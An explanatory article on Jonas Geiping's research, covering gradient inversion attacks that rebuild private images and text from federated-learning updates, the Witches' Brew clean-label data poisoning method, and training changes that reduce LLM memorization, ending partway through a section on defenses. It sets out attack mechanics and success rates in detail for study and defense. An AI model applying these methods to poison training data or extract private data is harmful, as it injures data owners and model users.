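# Jonas Geiping's early research on gradient inversion, data poisoning and memorization

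## Who Jonas Geiping is and what the three papers have in common

Jonas Geiping is a machine learning researcher in Tübingen, Germany, who works on the security, privacy and efficiency of AI models. Three papers that he wrote or co-wrote between 2020 and 2024 examine what happens to individual pieces of training data after a model learns from them. In *Inverting Gradients*, Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020) reconstructed images from the updates that users send to a server in federated learning, a form of training in which the images themselves stay on users' devices. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) made barely visible changes to a small share of an image classifier's training images, which caused the trained classifier to mislabel a specific image they had chosen in advance. In *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*,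 Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024) changed how language models are trained so that a model can learn from a text but is much less likely to recite it.

### Career and research questions

Geiping (2021) wrote his doctoral thesis, *Modern Optimization Techniques in Computer Vision*, at the University of Siegen under Michael Moeller. He submitted it in January 2021 and defended it that April. Optimization is the mathematics of making a chosen number as small or as large as possible. Most of the thesis is unrelated to security, and the early chapters are about dividing images into regions and reconstructing depth from special cameras. *Inverting Gradients* and *Witches' Brew* are chapters 5 and 6.

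They are connected to the rest by Geiping's interest in bilevel problems, which are optimization problems that contain another optimization problem. Tuning a program that removes noise from photographs is one example, because for every choice of settings the program has to find the cleanest image. Training a model is also an optimization problem, so anyone who wants to work backward from a trained model to its data, or to choose data that will make a model go wrong, faces a bilevel problem with training as the inner problem. Solving it directly is infeasible for a large neural network, since the attacker would have to trace the effect of each small change through the entire training run. Both 2020 attacks avoid having to do this.

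Tom Goldstein of the University of Maryland was the external examiner of the thesis. Geiping had spent a few months visiting Goldstein's group, and *Jonas Geiping*, a profile by the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences, lists later postdoctoral posts at both Maryland and Siegen. According to the *Research Overview* of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he started the Safety- and Efficiency-Aligned Learning group in October 2023. The institute runs the group jointly with the ELLIS Institute Tübingen.

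On the ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *Safety- and Efficiency- aligned Learning* page, the group asks of today's models, "Can we ever make these models 'safe', and how do we define this?" It also asks whether feasible technical fixes exist that reduce harm, how well one can train a model with little computing power, and whether changes that make a model more efficient also make it less safe. Two of the page's four examples of safety topics, data poisoning and privacy in federated learning, are the subjects of the 2020 papers. The other two are watermarks for machine-generated content and adversarial attacks on language models. In its *Research Overview*, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems gives training methods that reduce memorization as an example of the group's aims.

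### Who led each paper

| Paper | Preprint | Conference | Lead authors | Where they worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Inverting Gradients* | March 2020 | NeurIPS 2020 | Geiping, Hartmut Bauermeister and Hannah Dröge (equal) | Siegen |
| *Witches' Brew* | September 2020 | ICLR 2021 | Geiping and Liam Fowl (equal) | Siegen and Maryland |
| *Be like a Goldfish* | June 2024 | NeurIPS 2024 | Abhimanyu Hans | Maryland |

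NeurIPS and ICLR are two of the main conferences in machine learning. Each chapter of the thesis has a preface describing who did what. Geiping had the idea for *Inverting Gradients*, Dröge and Bauermeister ran the first experiments, and Bauermeister and Moeller supplied the theory. Fowl and Geiping came up with the strategy for *Witches' Brew* together, and Geiping programmed the attack. The dates in the table are slightly misleading about the order of ideas, because Geiping notes that the formula at the center of *Inverting Gradients* came out of the work on *Witches' Brew*, which appeared half a year later.

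His part in the goldfish paper was smaller. He is the ninth of eleven authors, and the other ten were all at Maryland. His own group was only eight months old when the preprint came out, but the paper seems to be part of a continuing collaboration rather than a project left over from before his new job. His publication list, Geiping's *Research*, has a series of papers with Goldstein's group from 2023 and 2024, including one on extracting users' text from federated learning and another on tampering with a model so that it leaks more of the data a later user trains it on. The Siegen connection also continued, and dblp's *Jonas Geiping*, an entry in a computer science bibliography, lists a 2025 workshop paper with Moeller on reconstructing training data.

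### How a training example leaves its mark

A model such as an image classifier is a formula with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them to reduce the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the model's outputs are. The gradient of the loss is a list showing, for each parameter, how the loss would change if that parameter increased slightly. In gradient descent, the training program repeatedly computes the gradient and moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

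A model with two parameters is small enough to train by hand. This example model takes a picture of two pixels, multiplies the first pixel by one parameter and the second by the other, and outputs the sum. The parameters start at 1 and 0. One training picture has the pixel values 3 and 4, and its correct output is 1. The model outputs 3, which is too high by 2. If the loss is half the squared error, the loss is 2, and the gradient is the error times the pixel values, which is 2 × (3, 4) = (6, 8). The training step multiplies the gradient by the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, and subtracts the result from the parameters. With a learning rate of 0.02, the parameters become 0.88 and −0.16, the output drops to 2, and the loss falls to 0.5. The error is now 1, so the next gradient is (3, 4).

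Both gradients are the picture multiplied by the error. Anyone who gets hold of (6, 8) can tell that the two pixels are in the ratio 3 to 4 without seeing them. In a deep network, the picture passes through many layers of calculation and can't be read off the gradient this directly. But the program still computes the gradient from the picture, and Geiping and colleagues expect that in most vision models the gradient has more entries than the picture has pixels. They point out that the difficulty of recovering the picture also depends on how far the calculation departs from simple multiplication and addition, and on how much small errors grow when one runs it in reverse.

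Real training involves many examples. With θ for the parameters, τ for the learning rate, $\ell_1$ to $\ell_N$ for the losses on the $N$ training examples, and ∇ for "gradient of", one step of gradient descent is

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \tau \left( \nabla \ell_1(\theta_{\text{old}}) + \nabla \ell_2(\theta_{\text{old}}) + \dots + \nabla \ell_N(\theta_{\text{old}}) \right).$$

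In practice, each step usually covers a small random batch of the examples rather than all $N$. The sum has one term per example, and all three papers concern these terms. A server that receives a user's term can try to reconstruct the user's picture from it. Someone who alters a training picture changes its term, and therefore the direction in which the parameters move. Whoever runs the training can also leave terms out. In a language model, the loss has a separate term for every token (a word or piece of a word), and Hans and colleagues deliberately skip some of these.

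### Comparing gradients by direction

Both attacks of 2020 involve a search for pictures whose gradient resembles some given gradient, so they need a measure of resemblance. The measure is cosine similarity, which tells whether two lists of numbers point the same way and ignores how long they are. It runs from −1 for opposite directions through 0 for perpendicular ones to 1 for the same direction. To compute it, multiply the lists entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by both lengths:

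$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{\langle a, b \rangle}{\|a\| \, \|b\|}.$$

For the gradients (3, 4) and (6, 8) from the toy model, the products add up to 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 = 50. The lengths are 5 and 10 (by Pythagoras, √(9 + 16) and √(36 + 64)). So the similarity is 50 / (5 × 10) = 1, although one gradient is twice as long as the other. The ordinary distance between them is 5, so earlier attacks of this kind, which looked for the smallest distance, would treat them as a poor match.

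The two gradients came from the same picture at two moments of training, so cosine similarity is the more useful measure here. The gradient got shorter as the model improved, but its direction, which carries the information about the picture, stayed the same. Geiping and colleagues make much the same argument about real networks in *Inverting Gradients*. They say that a gradient's length only reflects how far training has come on an example, while its direction can carry a lot of information about the example itself. *Witches' Brew* uses cosine similarity for a more practical reason. Gradient lengths vary so much during training that Geiping and colleagues considered it infeasible to find altered pictures that match the desired gradient exactly throughout. Matching the direction was enough in most of their experiments, though plain distance worked better for small, thin networks.

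The two attacks are the same in one extreme case, where the poisoner may change a single training picture as much as they like. The best choice is then to turn it into a copy of the picture they want the model to get wrong, and searching for that copy is the reconstruction problem of *Inverting Gradients*. Geiping treats this case in the thesis as a sanity check on the poisoning method. The goldfish paper has no such link. Its method does not compare gradients, but it shares the sum of terms with the other two.

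### Threat models

Whether an attack works depends on what the attacker is allowed to do, so security researchers begin with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, wants and can change. In *Inverting Gradients* the attacker is an honest-but-curious server. It follows the training protocol and sends out the real model, but it stores the updates from individual users and tries to reconstruct their pictures. Geiping and colleagues do not allow it to redesign the model or send out manipulated parameters, and they note that the attack would be nearly trivial without these restrictions. The restricted version is the more interesting one because users could not detect such a server by inspecting what it sends them.

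Geiping and colleagues illustrate the threat model of *Witches' Brew* with an airport-style security system that classifies images of luggage. The attacker wants the system to pass one particular bag. To do this, they can slightly alter a small share of the training images, usually less than 1%, and a human who checks those images will still find every label correct. In the basic version, the attacker knows which type of network the victim will train, but not its random starting weights or the order of the training images. The attacker also can't alter the image of the bag that the system is later given to classify.

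The main experiments of the goldfish paper involve no attacker. Hans and colleagues worry that a model might reproduce a copyrighted or private passage in ordinary use, when a prompt happens to contain the start of that passage. They also test determined attackers, including one who has the opening of a training text and full control over how the model picks its next words.

### Differential privacy

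All three papers use differential privacy as the alternative for comparison. Differential privacy means training with added noise so that any single training example has a provably limited effect on the model. Suppose a company trains a model twice, once with your photograph in the data and once without it. If the training is differentially private, someone who studies the results will find it hard to tell which model was trained on the photograph.

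The usual method is to shorten each example's gradient to some maximum length during training and then add random noise. With a maximum of 1, the toy gradients (6, 8) and (3, 4) both shrink to (0.6, 0.8). Shortening limits how much the picture can change the parameters, but anyone who sees the gradient can still read the ratio of 3 to 4, so the noise has to hide it.

The noise also hides some of what the model should learn. Differential privacy "reduces the accuracy of the resulting models significantly," as Geiping and colleagues put it, and in the poisoning experiments Geiping found that it held off the attack only with a large drop in accuracy. Hans and colleagues add that it takes a lot of computing resources, especially for large language models. They offer no guarantee of their own, but they see a possible advantage for their method when the same document appears many times in the training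 data. Differential privacy fails in that case because its guarantee covers a single example, and each copy counts as a separate one.

*Witches' Brew* (2020) nevertheless describes strong differential privacy as the only existing defense that even partly works against the paper's attack. The preprint of *Inverting Gradients*, from the same year, concludes that it "remains the only way to guarantee security," which the version in the thesis softens to "possibly remains." But Geiping and colleagues also saw that its drawbacks give companies a reason to do without it. Without it, a company has no proven limit on the influence of any one training example, and somebody has to find out by experiment how much a single example can reveal about itself or change in the finished model, which is the question behind all three papers.

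## "Inverting Gradients": rebuilding private images from training updates

Federated learning lets many people or organizations train one model together without pooling their data. A server sends the current model to the participants. Each participant computes an update on their own data and sends it back, and the server averages the updates to improve the model. In the basic version, federated SGD, the update is a single gradient. In federated averaging, participants take several training steps and then send the updated parameters. Geiping and colleagues cite training on hospital data and text prediction on phones as real uses.

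People trusted this arrangement with private data because they thought that an update contains much less information than the data behind it, and that averaging over many examples makes it impossible to recover any one of them. Geiping and colleagues tested both beliefs from the position of the honest-but-curious server.

### Calculating the input of a layer

For the simplest networks, the server can calculate the picture directly. In the toy model with two pixels, the first gradient for the two parameters, or weights, was the error times the picture, 2 × (3, 4) = (6, 8). If the model also has a bias, a third parameter that starts at 0 and is added to the output, the gradient for the bias is the error itself, 2. The server receives all three numbers and divides (6, 8) by 2 to get the picture, (3, 4).

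A fully connected layer computes many such sums at once. If its input is $x$, its weights are $W$, its biases are $b$ and its output is $y = Wx + b$, then for each output $y_i$ and the matching row $W_i$ of the weights,

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_i} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial y_i}\, x, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial b_i} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial y_i}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L} / \partial W_i}{\partial \mathcal{L} / \partial b_i}.$$

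Any row will do, as long as its bias gradient is not zero.

Phong and colleagues had described this for a single layer in 2017, and Geiping and colleagues proved a more general result. Suppose a network contains a fully connected layer with a bias, and every layer before it is also fully connected, with or without a bias. If at least one output of each of these layers affects the loss, so that there is a nonzero value to divide by, then the gradient determines the network's input uniquely. The layers after the biased one can be of any kind. The proof works backward from the biased layer. The bias gradient gives that layer's output errors, and division gives its input. The chain rule then gives the output errors of the layer before it, and the server repeats the division until it recovers the image.

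Image classifiers rarely begin with a fully connected layer, so the server usually can't get the picture itself this way. But many end with one, and the server can calculate that layer's input, which is the network's final summary of the picture. Zhao and colleagues had already shown how to work out the correct label from the same layer.

Averaging is a bigger obstacle. With a second picture, (5, 0), whose error is 1, the summed gradients become (11, 8) for the weights and 3 for the bias. Division gives roughly (3.7, 2.7), which is neither picture. In *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*, Bouros and Liavas (2026) show that correctly scaled gradients from a fully connected layer are an affine combination of the inputs, meaning a mixture whose proportions add up to 1 (here two thirds and one third). They use this as an extra constraint when searching for the original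 pictures.

### Searching for an image with the right gradient

For deep image networks, the server has to search. It already has the model, and Geiping and colleagues assume it also knows the label. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Start with an image of random noise.
2. Compute the gradient that the model would produce for this image.
3. Score the image by comparing this gradient with the one the user sent, and add a penalty for noisy-looking images.
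4. Work out for every pixel whether making it brighter would raise or lower the score, and adjust the image.
5. Go back to step 2, and repeat this thousands of times.

In symbols, the server looks for the image $x$ that solves

$$\min_{x \in [0,1]^n} \; 1 - \cos\big(\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x,y),\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x^*,y)\big) + \alpha\, \mathrm{TV}(x).$$

Here $x^*$ is the user's picture, and the server receives only its gradient. TV stands for total variation, which adds up the differences between neighboring pixels. It is high for noise and low for most photographs, and α sets its weight. In step 4 the program keeps only the sign of each pixel's derivative, a technique from research on adversarial examples, and passes the signs to Adam, a standard optimizer that averages over recent steps. Because of this averaging, the pixels still change by different amounts, so the search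 can settle on accurate shades.

Zhu, Liu and Han had used the same loop in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019), but they minimized the squared Euclidean distance between the two gradients. Their optimizer, L-BFGS, estimates how the slope of the score changes from step to step. They tested their method on a four-layer network with random weights and smooth activation functions. Most modern networks use ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and has a sharp corner at that point. L-BFGS's estimates are unreliable for these networks because they involve higher derivatives that jump at the corner.

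Euclidean distance causes a problem in a trained network. The model already classifies most training images correctly, so their gradients are short, and the distance between two short gradients is small whatever the images look like. With cosine similarity, the server instead looks for an image that would change the model's predictions in the same way as the user's picture. This can't work if the gradient is exactly zero, but Geiping and colleagues point out that gradients rarely reach zero in practice, since training stops after a limited number of passes through the data.

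### How good the reconstructions were

Geiping and colleagues measured how closely a rebuilt image matched the original with the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which compares the two pixel by pixel. With pixel values between 0 and 1, PSNR is −10 times the base-10 logarithm of the mean squared error, in decibels (dB), so a higher value means a closer match. At 20 dB a typical pixel is off by 10% of the range from black to white, and at 40 dB by 1%.

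They compared the two methods on 100 small images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 × 32 pixel pictures, and gave the older method 16 attempts per image. One of the networks was the small one from Zhu and colleagues' work. The other was a ResNet20-4, a deeper network of a common modern type. These are the average PSNR values in dB:

| Method | Small network, untrained | Small network, trained | ResNet20-4, untrained | ResNet20-4, trained |
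|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance with L-BFGS | 46.25 | 13.24 | 10.29 | 6.90 |
| Cosine similarity with Adam | 18.00 | 18.08 | 19.83 | 13.95 |

The older method did much better on the small untrained network, where its copies were nearly perfect, but did badly everywhere else. On the trained ResNet, the new method's 13.95 dB still means an error of about 20% for a typical pixel, compared with 45% for the older one. But the new method's images were recognizable, and Geiping and colleagues thought they looked better than the ones from the untrained ResNet, which had scored almost 6 dB higher. PSNR is a crude measure here because a sharp picture of a frog scores badly if the frog is a few pixels too far left.

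In another test, on ten images and a trained ResNet-18, they changed one component of the method at a time. The full method reached 20.12 dB. Replacing Adam with L-BFGS lowered this the most, to 5.13 dB, while replacing cosine similarity with Euclidean distance lowered it to 15.13 dB. Removing total variation made little difference, giving 19.96 dB.

The most striking results are reconstructions of full-size photographs from ImageNet, a large labeled collection, using the gradients of a trained ResNet-152. The network's depth of 152 layers gave almost no protection. Geiping and colleagues tested every thousandth validation image, and leakage varied widely. Two photographs of tench (a fish) came out clearly, while the photograph of a black swan leaked almost nothing. The reconstructions also drifted toward typical members of the class, so a capercaillie had bluer feathers than in the photograph.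 Objects often moved, and a snake and a gecko each appeared twice. Geiping and colleagues attribute this to data augmentation, which trains the network on shifted or altered copies of images. Someone running the server could therefore learn what a photograph shows but still get the details and background wrong.

Averaging gradients over many images protected them, but not reliably. Most reconstructions from the average gradient of 100 CIFAR-100 images were unrecognizable, but Geiping and colleagues show five in which the object is still easy to make out. They had expected the distortion to affect all images about equally. Each photograph in a user's batch of 100 is therefore likely to stay private, but none is guaranteed to. Taking several local training steps before sending the update offered even less protection. For a single image and an untrained network, the reconstruction was just as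 good after 100 steps.

### Servers that tamper with the model

Geiping and colleagues chose to assume an honest server, but Geiping dropped this restriction in three follow-up papers with Goldstein's group in Maryland.

In *Robbing the Fed* (2021), Fowl, Geiping and colleagues let the server add a small component to the model, a fully connected layer in which every row measures the same property of an image, such as brightness, but has its own threshold. An image affects a row's gradient only if it is brighter than that row's threshold. When the server subtracts the gradients of two neighboring rows, every image cancels out except those whose brightness falls between the two thresholds. If there is only one such image, the division from the one-layer example gives an exact copy. Fowl and colleagues recovered a photograph of a minibus this way from a gradient averaged over 16,384 images.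 In a ResNet-18, this version of the attack adds only about 1% to the number of parameters.

A user who inspects the model might notice the extra layer. In *Fishing for User Data in Large-Batch Federated Learning via Gradient Magnification* (2022), Wen, Geiping and colleagues therefore leave the architecture alone and change only the parameter values the server sends out. The server lowers the model's confidence in one class, say fish, so that a picture of a fish produces a far larger gradient than anything else in the batch. The average gradient is then almost the gradient of that one picture, and the server can run the ordinary attack from *Inverting Gradients* on it. If the batch contains several fish, the server sets a threshold on some feature to single one out. Wen and colleagues prove that this succeeds with a probability of at least 1/e, about 37%, if the server knows how the feature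 is distributed.

In *Decepticons*, Fowl, Geiping and colleagues (2022) turn to text, which had seemed harder to attack. Even an honest server can tell from the gradient which words a user's text contains and roughly how often each appears. A server that alters the model's parameters can also recover the order of the words. A marker copied from the first token of each text lets the server identify which words came from the same text, even when the update is averaged over several users. The server can send the altered parameters to one group of users for a single round, and its next normal update overwrites the evidence.

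An average hides individuals only if they all contribute on a similar scale. If only one person in a room earns a salary, anyone who knows the average and the number of people can calculate that salary. The malicious server creates this situation, or arranges the contributions so that it can cancel out the unwanted ones. Secure aggregation, which uses cryptography to show the server only the sum of many users' updates, doesn't prevent this, although the server may not know whose picture it has found.

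### How realistic is the attack?

Researchers soon questioned the honest-server results. Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, found that the code for *Inverting Gradients* gives the server the mean and variance of the numbers inside the network for the user's private batch, which the server need not have. Many networks use these statistics to rescale the numbers, a step called batch normalization. Without the statistics, the attack still recovered a batch of 16 CIFAR-10 images with some loss of detail, but it produced nothing recognizable from a single ImageNet photograph. *Inverting Gradients* also openly assumes that the server knows the labels, which Huang and colleagues criticize. The server can work out the label of a single image, but not how many images in a batch share a label, and reconstructions get worse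 without that knowledge.

The most detailed reassessment is *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* by Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025, since revised). They set out to explain when and why gradient inversion fails, and they cite a 2025 survey of the field by Du and colleagues for the view that realistic settings limit it much more than the early demonstrations suggested.

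They attacked five modern ImageNet classifiers in their standard configurations, with one image per update and known labels. Only Swin-T gave a partial reconstruction, with rough shapes and colors, and adding a second image to the batch reduced that to noise. SwinV2-T and ConvNeXt-T leaked faint traces of color. MaxViT-T and ViT-B/16 gave almost only noise.

An attack can fail just because the search was poor, so Valadi and colleagues devised a test for this. They move in a straight line from a noise image to the user's real picture and compare each step with ten random steps of the same length. For three object detectors in normal training, about nine times out of ten, at least one random step improved the score more than the step toward the real picture, so the score can't guide a search that starts from noise. In versions of ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T for small images, the score did favor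 the real picture, but the attack still failed. Valadi and colleagues suspect that many different images produce nearly the same gradient in these networks.

Small design choices can determine whether an attack works. A ResNet-18 was vulnerable when normalization came before each convolution and resistant when it came after. Valadi and colleagues also show that attackers can sometimes recover the statistics missing in Huang and colleagues' experiments. Some users share the running averages that batch normalization keeps. With the usual settings and a single local step, ten times the new average minus nine times the old one gives the exact mean of the private batch.

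They conclude that reconstruction is improbable in modern, well-optimized configurations, but they exclude malicious servers and learned priors, which are models trained on other images that steer the reconstruction toward plausible pictures. They note that one attack with such a prior, GradViT (2022), reconstructed 224 × 224 images from vision transformers. They leave open whether their conclusion holds for text and tabular data, and they warn that common medical imaging setups resemble the ones from which they could reconstruct images. Each experiment also used only one target image.

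Five of the seven authors work at Scaleout Systems, including its CEO, Andreas Hellander (profiled in Uppsala University's *Uppsala innovation in cyber security to help NATO*, 2025). Scaleout's business is federated learning software, which it offers as an open-source toolkit and an enterprise version for production use, so it benefits if customers believe that updates are safe to share. The code is public and the paper discusses its limits at length, but its measurements deserve more trust than its general conclusion.

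That verdict already doesn't cover some attacks from 2026. In *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026) recovered 94–100% of the images in ImageNet batches of up to 128, exactly and with their labels, from a single update sent to an honest server. Their attack calculates the images instead of searching for them, using an idea from error-correcting codes. A decoder for such codes finds a mixture with only one unknown component, solves for it, subtracts it from the other mixtures and repeats. Valadi and colleagues had excluded attacks that calculate images because these typically need a tampered model, but this one doesn't. The Swin-T result can still hold because it concerns searches, but adding a second image to the batch is clearly not a general defense.

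*Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) uses a learned prior to attack vision transformers that users fine-tune through small add-on matrices. The server searches only among images that a pretrained generator can produce, which makes the search much smaller. In *A Path Integral Surrogate for Multi-Step Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning*, Ghosh and Bhattacharya (2026) got better reconstructions than earlier methods from updates that combine several local steps, though on small images.

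### The Swedish hospital project

In the fall of 2022, the Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection (IMY) advised two healthcare providers, Region Halland and Sahlgrenska University Hospital, that wanted to use federated learning to predict which heart failure patients would be readmitted within 30 days. The trial setup used no real patient data. In its final report, *Federerad maskininlärning mellan två vårdgivare* (2023), IMY considers whether the providers would disclose patient data to each other by exchanging model weights.

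IMY concluded that they might be, because the weights could "remember" personal data. It named two attacks that one provider could use on the other. Membership inference tests whether a given patient's record was in the training data, and model inversion tries to rebuild the records from the finished model. The providers thought such an attack would take expertise, intent and a couple of weeks of work. IMY's *English Summary* describes it as possible, "albeit cumbersome." Patient data is generally secret under Swedish law, and IMY did not assess whether an exception applied. It also stressed that its conclusion did not cover every form of federated learning.

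According to Valadi and colleagues, this is why the project was not extended. They present the case as one about gradient inversion, but IMY's report describes other attacks, in which the attacker is the other hospital with the finished model, not a server with a single update. Their experiments on photographs would not have answered IMY's question, which was about tables of ages and lengths of stay. They acknowledge that the project used tables. They also report that Swedish authorities have since become more favorable to federated learning, provided the risks are properly assessed. One of the paper's authors works at AI Sweden, the national AI center that supported the hospital project.

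A follow-up article, *Can the use of privacy enhancing technologies enable federated learning*, tested differential privacy and fully homomorphic encryption on the problems IMY had raised. It found the encryption promising, because it lets a server combine updates it can't read. But the other hospital must still be able to read the combined model to use it, and Huang and colleagues had pointed out in 2021 that a curious participant can attack that model even under homomorphic encryption.

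## "Witches' Brew": planting a chosen error through slightly altered training images

In data poisoning, an attacker adds or changes training examples so that a model someone else trains on them behaves the way the attacker wants. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) distinguish several aims in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Availability poisoning makes a model worse overall, which its owner will usually notice in routine tests. Backdoor poisoning teaches the model to react to a trigger, such as a small patch that the attacker can later add to any picture. Targeted poisoning changes the model's answer for only a few inputs the attacker picked beforehand.

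*Witches' Brew* is a targeted attack that alters only training images, so in the luggage example the bag goes through unchanged. With a backdoor, the attacker would have to put a trigger on the bag, such as a sticker. In a test-time attack, they would leave the training data alone and alter the image of the bag to fool the finished model. Pixel values range from 0 to 255, and Geiping and colleagues usually let each one change by at most 8 or 16. This is called clean-label poisoning because the labels stay correct. The system still works normally on other images, with accuracy on CIFAR-10 falling by only about 0.1 percentage points.

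The victim trains a model starting from random parameters. This is the hardest case for the attacker, who can't know what parameters the model will have when it trains on the altered images.

### Poison Frogs and MetaPoison

The attacker wants the changes that minimize the target's loss under the wrong label. This is a bilevel problem because that loss depends on parameters that the victim reaches only by training on the changed images. Earlier attacks also had to avoid solving it directly.

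An image network turns a picture into a list of features, and its last layer uses them to choose a label. *Poison Frogs* (2018), by Ali Shafahi and colleagues, takes a shortcut by altering training images until their features nearly match the target's. A model that learns the label of the altered images then tends to give the target the same label. This works well when the victim fine-tunes an existing model, or trains it a little further, because the features hardly change. A network trained from scratch develops new features, and the match usually disappears.

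*MetaPoison* (2020), which Geiping co-wrote with W. Ronny Huang and others, was the first attack of this kind to succeed against deep networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. The attacker takes 24 models at different stages of training, simulates two steps of the victim's training on each with the altered images, adjusts the pixels, and repeats this 60 times. Geiping and colleagues estimate that this takes about 8,900 epochs, or passes through the training data, while the victim models in their own experiments trained for 40.

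### Imitating the gradient of a wrong label

An attacker with no restrictions would add a picture of the bag to the training data with the label "safe," and the picture's gradient would push the parameters toward the wrong answer. In *Witches' Brew*, the attacker instead alters other pictures, which still look harmless, until their combined gradient points in the same direction.

The two-pixel toy model shows how this is possible. With its parameters at 1 and 0, it outputs 2 for the target picture (2, 2). If the attacker wants it to output 4, the gradient for that wrong answer is −2 × (2, 2) = (−4, −4). Two other pictures with correct labels can produce a gradient in the same direction. For (1, 0), the model outputs 1 instead of 3, so the gradient is (−2, 0). For (0, 1), it outputs 0 instead of 2, so the gradient is (0, −2). These add up to (−2, −2), which has a cosine similarity of 1 with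 the attacker's gradient, although neither picture resembles the target. After one training step on the pair with a learning rate of 0.1, the parameters are 1.2 and 0.2, and the output for the target rises to 2.8.

In general, the attacker has $P$ training images $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$, and looks for small changes $\Delta_i$ that solve

$$\min_{\|\Delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; 1 - \cos\Big(\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x^t, y^{\text{adv}}),\; \sum_{i=1}^{P} \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x_i + \Delta_i, y_i)\Big).$$

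Here $x^t$ is the target, $y^{\text{adv}}$ is the wrong label, and ε is the most that any pixel value may change. The cosine term is the same as in *Inverting Gradients*, except that the attacker chooses the gradient to match instead of receiving it from a user.

The attacker takes one model trained on clean data, keeps its parameters fixed, and picks images from the class they want the target mistaken for. To make a model classify an otter as a Labrador retriever, for example, they alter pictures of Labradors. Finding the alterations doesn't require the rest of the training set or any simulated training, so it takes about as much computation as a single epoch.

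It isn't obvious that a match at one moment should affect the end of a long training run. Geiping and colleagues offer a partial explanation, adapted from a classical theorem in optimization. Call the target's loss under the wrong label the adversarial loss, and let γ be the angle between its gradient and the gradient of the victim's ordinary training loss. A training step of size τ also lowers the adversarial loss as long as

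$$\tau K < \cos \gamma \; \frac{\|\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}\|}{\|\nabla \mathcal{L}\|},$$

where $K$ limits how quickly the adversarial gradient can change as the parameters move. (The theorem in the main text has the fraction upside down, but the proof in the appendix has it this way around.) If this holds throughout, and from some point on the angle stays below 90 degrees by a fixed margin, the adversarial gradient shrinks to zero. The victim, who only wants to reduce their own loss, has then also brought the attacker's loss to a point where small changes no longer improve it.

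The theorem's weak point is its assumption about the angle. It needs alignment through most of the training, but the attacker optimizes the alignment for a single set of parameters. A zero gradient also doesn't guarantee a low adversarial loss, and the theorem is about plain gradient descent, while real victims train on small random batches. Geiping and colleagues checked the alignment in a ResNet-18. In clean training it turned negative after the first phase, so ordinary learning worked against the attacker, but with the poison it stayed positive, which supports the explanation without proving it. In the description of an invited talk three years later, Geiping (2023) still listed the principles of data poisoning among the fundamental questions that researchers don't understand well.

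### How often it worked

For each main result on CIFAR-10, Geiping and colleagues drew ten random pairs of a target image and a wrong class. They made one poisoned dataset per pair and trained eight new networks on it. The attack counted as successful only if the network assigned the target to that wrong class. Each dataset contained 500 poisoned images, 1% of the 50,000 training images. They also tested the two older attacks and Bullseye Polytope, a refinement of Poison Frogs that surrounds the target's features with those of several poisoned images.

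| Attack | Six-layer network | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| *Witches' Brew* | 86.25% | 90% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 78.75% | 3.75% |
| Poison Frogs | 52.5% | 1.25% |
| MetaPoison | 35% | 42.5% |

The comparison is slightly unfair to MetaPoison, which was tuned for smaller pixel changes combined with a shift in color. The collapse of the two feature-based attacks on the deeper network is more informative, since one would expect it when features change between training runs.

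Data augmentation, in which the victim randomly shifted, cropped and mirrored the training images, cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 32.5%. The rate rose to 91.25% when the attacker applied the same kinds of random changes while preparing the poison. With the budget still at 1%, success per target also fell as the attacker chose more targets, from 90% for one to 65% for two and about 36% for four.

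A benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues used 100 fixed cases and pixel changes of at most 8. Poison made with a ResNet-18 succeeded there 45% of the time against that network, 36% against MobileNet-V2, and 8% against VGG11, whose design is quite different. Earlier attacks succeeded 0% to 4% of the time. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's architecture can prepare the poison on several kinds of network at once. With two models of each type, success against VGG11 rose to 35%.

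The paper became known for its ImageNet results, because nobody had poisoned a full-size dataset like this before. Altering 0.05% of the training images, about 640, compromised a ResNet-18 80% of the time, with pixel values changed by at most 8. Preparing the poison took less than four GPU hours, compared with an estimated 500 GPU days for MetaPoison. But according to the appendix, Geiping and colleagues trained only one ImageNet model for each of the ten cases, so 80% means eight models out of ten. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 97%.

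A smaller test covers the likely case where a victim collects only some of the images the attacker put online. When the victim used a random half of the ImageNet training data, the attack worked in all five runs, and with 30% of the data it worked in three of five.

Geiping and colleagues also uploaded a poisoned ImageNet to Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains a model without revealing its design. The attack could influence the model, but it was far from reliable. They used one target, an otter, and trained five times. The planted label, "Labrador retriever", was among the model's top five answers every time, but its first answer only once. For this test, they had raised the limit on pixel changes to 32, which makes the alterations easier to see.

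### Defenses

The usual defense in 2020 was to look for suspicious images and discard them. Geiping and colleagues found that the features of their poisoned images were spread out much like those of clean ones. When a filter discarded 500 images, an average of 248 were poisoned, compared with 200 for random choice. This was a hard test for the filter, however, because 4% of the training set was poisoned, and all 2,000 of those images were in one class of 5,000. An outlier detector can't do much when 40% of a class is poisoned.

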